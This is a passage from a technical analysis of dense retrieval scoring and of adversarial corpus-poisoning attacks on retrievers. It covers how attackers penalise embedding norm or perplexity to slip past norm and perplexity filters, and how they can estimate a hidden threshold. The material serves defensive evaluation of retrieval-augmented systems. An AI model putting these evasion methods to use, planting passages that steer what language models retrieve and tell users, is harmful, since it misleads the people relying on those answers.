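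Switching an existing encoder to cosine without retraining it hurts retrieval more. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the switch reduced Contriever's accuracy from 56.7% to 49.8%, a relative loss of 12%. Feng and Watanabe trained a version of Contriever to use length, and it lost 18% of its ranking quality when they ignored length. Normalising discards the information that such an encoder stores in length. An encoder trained with cosine from the start has to store that information in direction.

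These averages also hide large differences between datasets. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the dot product scored 73.6 and cosine 67.1. On ArguAna, where Li and colleagues found that adversarial passages had norms five times those of ordinary passages, cosine scored 49.7 and the dot product 45.0. Training Contriever for cosine would improve search on ArguAna while removing the advantage of long vectors.

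### Normalising only the passages

The third column of scores in the last table comes from a variant that scales passages to length one but leaves queries alone. A system can normalise the query, the passage, both or neither, which gives four scores:

| Scaled to length one | Score | For a given query, ranks passages by |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (dot product) | ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ | ‖p‖ cos θ |
| Query only | ‖p‖ cos θ | ‖p‖ cos θ |
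| Passage only | ‖q‖ cos θ | cos θ |
| Both (cosine) | cos θ | cos θ |

Normalising only the queries gave Contriever its best BEIR score in the main comparison, 44.0, but it doesn't protect against long adversarial vectors because it leaves the dot-product ranking unchanged. Normalising only the passages removes the advantage of a long vector, since the query's norm stays in the score but doesn't affect the ranking.

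If the search ranking is the same as under cosine, the better BEIR score must come from training. The loss turns scores into probabilities using exponentials, so a larger query norm, which multiplies all the scores for that query, makes the probabilities more extreme. Suppose a relevant passage's cosine is 0.1 higher than an irrelevant one's, and the fixed multiplier is 20. With a query of norm 1, the relevant passage gets e² ≈ 7 times the probability of the other. With a query of norm 2, it gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times. The encoder can adjust the norm of each query as it learns, and Feng and Watanabe found that it learned better directions as a result. When they scored both by cosine, encoders trained with normalised passages beat those trained with cosine by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

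On Contriever, this variant recovered about 60% of the gap between cosine and the dot product on BEIR, and 90% on questions that need several facts. On RetroMAE, another retriever built on BERT, it scored 41.2 on BEIR, compared with 40.1 for the dot product and 38.3 for cosine. But on FEVER, the Contriever version scored 62.0, which was lower than even cosine.

Feng and Watanabe also passed the top five passages to a language model and counted how many of its answers were exactly correct. On TriviaQA, the model got 39.0% right with the dot product, 37.7% with normalised passages and 32.3% with cosine. On Natural Questions, the figures were 24.5%, 22.8% and 23.0%, so normalising only the passages had no advantage over cosine there.

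A fifth variant lets the encoder learn how strongly to normalise. It divides each passage embedding by its norm raised to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, as in dot product, and 1 normalises it fully, as in cosine similarity. The power started at 0.5 and hardly moved in training, so the final score grows roughly with the square root of the passage's norm. If an adversarial embedding were five times the ordinary length, its advantage would shrink from a factor of 5 to about 2.2. The advantage still has no upper limit, whereas clipping sets one by counting no passage as longer than L.

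### When training with the dot product fails

For some encoders, the defender gives up nothing by avoiding the dot product, because training with it works badly. These are Feng and Watanabe's BEIR scores for three such cases:

| Starting point | Cosine | Dot product | Only passages normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 language model, 82,000 examples | 42.6 | 15.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 language model, 503,000 examples | 44.8 | 13.4 | 45.3 |
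| Contriever's architecture with random weights | 24.4 | 13.4 | 21.1 |
| E5, without its normalising step except under cosine | 45.6 | 26.0 | 24.7 |

Qwen3 is a general language model with no earlier training for search. Feng and Watanabe say that such a model must learn the link between norm and relevance from scratch, which takes more data. But the dot product's score fell from 15.4 to 13.4 with six times as much data, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Feng and Watanabe chose the learning rate using cosine similarity and used it for every variant, which may have put the dot product at a disadvantage. Each Qwen3 result comes from one training run.

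E5 was originally trained with a final step that scales every embedding to length one. Removing that step damaged the encoder under both alternatives, even the one that scales passages back to length one. Normalising only the passages is a reasonable choice for Contriever, RetroMAE and Qwen3, but E5 did far better when both queries and passages stayed normalised, at least with the smaller training set.

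### Passage length

The choice of score can also change the length in words of the retrieved texts. In the *BEIR* benchmark paper, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a small language model on MS MARCO, one with cosine and one with the dot product, keeping all other settings identical. The cosine version retrieved shorter documents than the dot-product version on every dataset. Thakur and colleagues attribute the dot-product version's tendency to retrieve longer documents to the larger norms of those documents' embeddings.

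On TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific papers about the coronavirus, the dot-product version scored 15.3 points higher on search quality than the cosine version, because it mostly retrieved entries that included an abstract. It scored lower on most of the other datasets.

This seems to conflict with the later result that the dot product helps Contriever on BEIR. A likely reason is that Thakur and colleagues started from a general language model, while Contriever had already learned to match texts before Feng and Watanabe trained it further. The dot product also did poorly in their Qwen3 results, which fits this explanation. The large gain on TREC-COVID also didn't carry over to Contriever, which scored 47.3 with the dot product and 46.1 with cosine.

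Whether a cosine encoder prefers short documents also depends on the model and the collection. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) compared cosine encoders of different sizes from the GTR family. On six datasets, larger encoders retrieved longer documents. On one of these, a collection of arguments called Touché-2020, the largest encoder's results were on average twice as long as the smallest one's. TREC-COVID was the exception, where the largest encoder retrieved much shorter documents than the smaller ones. A defender who normalises the embeddings of a collection with many near-empty entries, such as papers listed by title alone, should check whether those entries crowd out the full texts.

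## What happens when the attacker penalises norm

On Contriever-ms, filtering out every passage whose norm exceeds the largest benign norm removes the passages of an attacker who ignores norms. An attacker who knows about the limit can instead search for passages that rank high and stay below it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried this by penalising long embeddings during optimisation. Their attack still reached 9.6% of queries despite the filter, and a better attack would probably reach more.

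### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

A detector can look excellent when the attacker does nothing to avoid it. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool that looks for items close to an unusually large number of queries. On two image collections, it found every planted item with an alert budget of 0.1%. The attackers in that test had no access to the detection logic, an assumption the paper defends as realistic.

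The assumption is harder to defend for a norm filter, since the rule is simple and the idea of looking for abnormal norms has been public since 2023. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help much, because a white-box attacker has the encoder and can measure the norms of ordinary text. Suppose the attacker embeds 100,000 public passages and the defender sets T from 8.8 million similar ones. The attacker's largest norm exceeds T only if the longest of all 8.9 million embeddings is in the attacker's sample, which has a probability of about 1.1%. The attacker can therefore find a safe limit without seeing any of the defender's data.

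Statistical detectors can fail badly once an attacker adapts to them. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) studies attackers who hide data inside stored embeddings. After the attacker adapted, one detector scored the attacker's embeddings as more normal than its own clean training data.

### A penalty on length

The standard attack maximises c · p, the passage's dot product with the query centroid. Ben-Tov and Sharif call their modified version GASLITE-L2, after the L2 norm, another name for the length of a vector. It maximises

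c · p − α‖p‖

where α, the penalty weight, is a positive number that the attacker chooses. A word substitution that lengthens the embedding is now worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than α times the added length.

In the earlier example, the centroid and passage A are both at (3, 4), and passage B is at (5, 12). B scores 63 and A scores 25, so the standard attack would choose B. With a penalty weight of 4.8, B's total is 63 − 4.8 × 13 = 0.6 and A's is 25 − 4.8 × 5 = 1, so the attack would choose A, the shorter and better-aligned passage.

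### The test on Contriever-ms

The test used ten passages for each of the eight concepts and the same filter as before. Without a penalty or a filter, the attack reached the top ten for 99.9% of unseen queries. The penalty lowered the norms substantially, and the attack then reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries after filtering. The older attacks that Ben-Tov and Sharif used for comparison reached about 0%.

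Those older attacks are weak baselines even without a filter. Pasting sample queries into a single passage had no success on Contriever-ms. A single passage from the 2023 attack reached 27.5% of a concept's queries on average, but the standard deviation across concepts was 39.4 points, so it must have worked well on a few concepts and poorly on most others.

The penalised attack could have failed on the other 90% of queries in two ways. Some passages may still have had norms above the limit, so the filter removed them. Others may have passed the filter but ranked too low to succeed. The difference matters to a defender because an attacker with better control of the norm could fix the first kind of failure, while the second may be unavoidable when norms stay below the limit.

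The 9.6% success rate could result from few passages getting through the filter, or from many getting through but each reaching few queries. Each of the ten passages targets one group of a concept's queries. If the groups are equal in size and only one passage gets through but reaches every query in its group, the success rate is 10%. The rate is also 10% if all ten get through but each reaches only a tenth of the queries in its group.

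Ben-Tov and Sharif give some evidence for both kinds of loss. In an earlier version of their paper, which used the same penalty weight, they report that GASLITE-L2 mostly failed to reach low norms. In the published version, they report that the penalty significantly reduced the norms. Both can be true, because a norm that falls from 4 to 2.5 has dropped a lot but is still above a limit near 2. If that happened often, the filter caught many of the penalised passages.

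They also tried a range of penalty weights and found that success fell sharply once norms dropped below about 2, near the top of the benign range. This suggests that staying below the limit weakens the attack. But success was apparently measured by the average similarity score, not the share of queries reached. Cutting a passage's norm from 3 to 2 lowers its score by a third even if its direction stays the same. The drop in score therefore doesn't show how many queries the lower-norm passages lost, or whether their directions matched the queries less well.

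### Why a linear penalty misses the limit

The form of the penalty may explain much of the weak result. If φ is the angle between the passage and the centroid, the penalised objective is

c · p − α‖p‖ = ‖p‖ (‖c‖ cos φ − α)

At a fixed angle, the expression in brackets is constant, so the objective is linear in the norm. A longer embedding is always better if that expression is positive, and a shorter one if it is negative. T does not appear in the objective, so nothing makes the search settle just below it.

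A penalty weight of 4.8 moves A, at (3, 4), ahead of B, but the attacker still gains by lengthening A. A's bracketed term is positive, at 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, so an embedding ten times as long in the same direction would have a total of 10 instead of 1. At a weight of 5.2, the bracketed term is −0.2, and the best length for A is zero.

Lengthening the embedding helps the attacker only when cos φ is greater than α / ‖c‖. If that ratio is 0.7, a passage with a cosine of 0.6 scores better with a shorter embedding, and one with a cosine of 0.8 scores better with a longer one. A search that starts from poorly aligned text could therefore shorten the embedding at first, then lengthen it as the cosine rises. The ratio also varies between groups of queries because their centroids differ in length. Ben-Tov and Sharif used one weight for the whole filter test, so the penalty may have been too weak for some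 groups and too strong for others.

Real text makes the problem less extreme, because an encoder won't produce every combination of norm and direction. A passage may have to lose some alignment to become longer or shorter, and that can create a best norm somewhere in the middle. But a linear penalty can still miss the passage that an attacker would want. Suppose the search could produce only these three passages and the filter's limit is 2.0:

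| Passage | Norm | Score | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.8 | Total, weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Y | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Z | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

Y is the best passage that the filter would accept, but no penalty weight makes the search choose it. Y beats X only if the weight is below 0.6, and it beats Z only if the weight is above 0.95. As the weight rises, the search switches from Z, which the filter removes, to X, which is weaker than Y.

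If Y scored 2.2 instead, a weight of 1.0 would select it. How well a linear penalty works on Contriever-ms therefore depends on how much alignment a passage gains or loses as its norm changes.

A defender wants to know the highest success rate among all passages below T, which GASLITE-L2 doesn't directly search for. The 9.6% comes from one form of attack with one penalty weight, so it is a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

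### What ordinary norms allow

Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulated ideal attack gives a better idea of how much an attacker can still do under the filter. Its vectors have norms at the 99th percentile of norms for ordinary passages, so a limit set at the largest benign norm would let them all through.

Ben-Tov and Sharif report how 100 of these vectors did on Contriever-ms against queries of every kind, next to 100 passages from the standard attack, which had no limit on norm:

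| Queries | Ideal vectors, top 10 | GASLITE text, top 10 | Ideal vectors, top 100 | GASLITE text, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 62.0% | 53.9% | 94.1% | 79.3% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5% | 73.1% | 96.8% | 90.1% |

In all four comparisons, vectors that the filter would accept did at least as well as text whose embeddings could have any norm. The geometry of Contriever-ms therefore doesn't protect it from well-aimed embeddings of ordinary length. The task was also harder than in the filter test, which targeted single concepts, although the attacker had 100 vectors instead of ten.

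The query about Hopalong Cassidy's horse shows why an adversarial passage with an ordinary norm can still rank highly. The second-best genuine passage for that query scored 1.75 on Contriever-ms, so the tenth-best scored no more than that. The query's norm is 1.53, so an adversarial passage with a norm of 2 would need a cosine of at most 0.57 to reach the top ten. The earlier formula for the highest possible average cosine gives 0.57 for one passage over 100 queries if the queries average a cosine of about 0.32 with one another. Queries about one concept could easily be that similar, since even the random biographies in *MultiContrievers* nearly were.

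However, an attacker has to find text whose embedding nearly matches the ideal vector. Against queries of every kind on MS MARCO, GASLITE's text achieved 97% of the ideal vectors' success on Contriever and 87% on Contriever-ms, but only 20% to 33% on ANCE, mMPNet, Arctic, E5 and GTR-T5. On the other two encoders, the ideal vectors themselves reached only about 1% of queries, so the ratios mean little. On the Contriever models, a longer vector seems to make up for not pointing in exactly the ideal direction, and the norm filter removes that advantage.

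If text below the limit on Contriever-ms also achieved 20% to 33% of the ideal success, 100 passages would reach about 12% to 20% of MS MARCO queries of every kind. This estimate is rough because the fractions come from other encoders. Text comes closer to the ideal when the queries are about one concept, as in the filter test.

Pathak and Sharma also measured how much similarity is lost when vectors are turned into text. On BGE, a cosine encoder, they used the HotFlip method to find documents whose embeddings pointed towards a target query. The documents had an average cosine of 0.77 with their targets, compared with 1 for a perfect vector, but for 92% of the targets, a single document still scored high enough to enter the results. For the query about the horse, a passage with a cosine of 0.77 and a norm of 2 would score about 2.4 on Contriever-ms, above the best genuine passage's 1.97.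 Each of their documents targeted a single query, though, which is easier than targeting a whole concept.

### The perplexity filter

Ben-Tov and Sharif's perplexity filter, like the norm filter, takes its limit from the most extreme benign passage. Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to a passage's words could separate adversarial passages from ordinary ones almost perfectly. To get past the filter, the attacker again adds a penalty, this time a multiple of the passage's log perplexity, and considers only replacement words to which the language model assigns a high probability.

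The adaptive attack did much better against this filter. The earlier version of the paper says the fluent variant kept roughly half of the attack's success while matching the perplexity of benign passages. Standard GASLITE reached 70% of queries on E5, so the fluent variant would have reached about 35%. The variants with fewer optimised words had slightly higher perplexity.

| | Norm filter | Perplexity filter |
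|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Contriever-ms, dot product | E5, cosine |
| Standard attack, no filter | 99.9% | 70% |
| Adaptive attack, after the filter | 9.6% | roughly 35% |
| Share of success kept | about a tenth | about half |

The tests used different encoders, so the table doesn't prove that norm is harder to disguise than odd wording. On Contriever-ms, the standard attack depended heavily on large norms, and penalising norm lowers the score because the norm is a factor in it. On E5, the score includes neither norm nor fluency. A fluent passage's embedding can point in the same direction as a garbled one's if the attacker can find the right words. When Ben-Tov and Sharif increased the weight on fluency, the attack's success declined only moderately.

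The fluent variant also stayed further below the perplexity limit than it needed to. Its weight was set so that passages would have about the average perplexity of benign text, but the filter rejects only passages above the maximum. An attacker who aimed closer to the maximum might have kept more of the original success. The norm-penalised attack, by contrast, had trouble getting below the norm limit at all.

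Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the two filters separately. To evade both, an attacker would have to find fluent text whose embedding has a small norm and still points towards the target queries. This should be harder than evading either filter alone, but their results can't show how much harder.

### A real trade-off or a weak attack

The 9.6% may reflect a trade-off that the filter forces on attackers and that weakens the attack. Length helps an attack a lot on Contriever-ms, so an attacker who gives it up has to align the embedding more closely with the centroid. But closer alignment may itself lengthen the embedding, because Contriever-ms averages its token vectors and the average is long when they all point towards the centroid. A norm penalty could then reduce alignment as well as length. If this effect is strong, no choice of penalty would fully restore the attack.

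The other explanation is that the attack was under-optimised. Ben-Tov and Sharif favour it and expect further work to improve the trade-off between norm and success. The linear penalty is a specific reason to agree with them, and the ideal vectors show that a vector can have an ordinary norm and still achieve a high success rate.

Attacks on cosine encoders can't gain anything from length, so they provide a further check. Even on aMPNet, the most resistant of the original five, ten GASLITE passages did almost three times as well as the penalised attack on Contriever-ms. A newer tool, *TROPT* (2026), also optimised passages for cosine alone. With ten passages about Harry Potter in MS MARCO, it reached between 72% and 76% of 62 unseen queries on E5 and on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The OpenAI model is available only through an online service, so the attack on it worked without the encoder's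 weights.

An attacker on Contriever-ms who stays below T faces a similar task, with the small advantage that every adversarial passage can have a norm as large as the largest benign one. The ideal vectors did better on Contriever-ms than on any cosine encoder except Arctic, so there is little sign that it is unusually hard to attack by direction, though it might still be harder than E5 or Arctic.

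Zhong and colleagues partly anticipated this problem when they proposed using norms as a defence, warning that attacks aimed at particular kinds of query might be harder to detect this way. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a passage aimed at similar queries can compete with a shorter vector.

The second reading therefore has more support, although the trade-off is probably real too. Removing the benefit of length should lower the success rate of attacks on Contriever-ms from the original 99.9%, perhaps to the range seen on cosine encoders. A defender who plans around a 9.6% success rate is assuming that attackers will use a poorly suited penalty.

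### Later tests

More recent studies come close to this question without answering it. *RAGSentinel* (2026) includes an attack that tries to get around a norm limit, but the limit applies to a different quantity, a shift that the defence computes for each retrieved document. The defence keeps only the most responsive dimensions of each shift, then shortens any shift that exceeds the limit. The limit is the median length for the retrieved documents plus the median absolute deviation, which measures how far the lengths typically are from the median. One very long shift hardly affects this limit. For example, if the lengths are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the median is 1.2, the deviation is 0.1 and the limit is 1.3.

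The attack also differs in design from GASLITE-L2. It generates a pool of candidate passages for each query, then selects among them using its own simulation of the defence. This kind of selection can handle a fixed limit directly, because the attacker can discard every candidate above the limit and keep the best of the rest. Testing the norm filter with a similar attack would avoid the main weakness of a linear penalty.

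Other recent work leaves out either the norm or the defence. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the defence and can optimise against it, and whose target queries don't overlap with the ones the defender uses for checking. This is a demanding test, but the system stores only unit-length embeddings, so there is no norm to filter. Li and colleagues (2026) studied newer encoders and tested passages on queries the attacker hadn't used, but without a filter.

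A more informative test would use Contriever-ms again, set the limit at the largest benign norm, and search for the best-scoring text below that limit. It would also measure how many passages the filter removes and how well the remaining ones rank. Running the same test on mMPNet would show whether the filter has any effect on an encoder where adversarial norms grow little.
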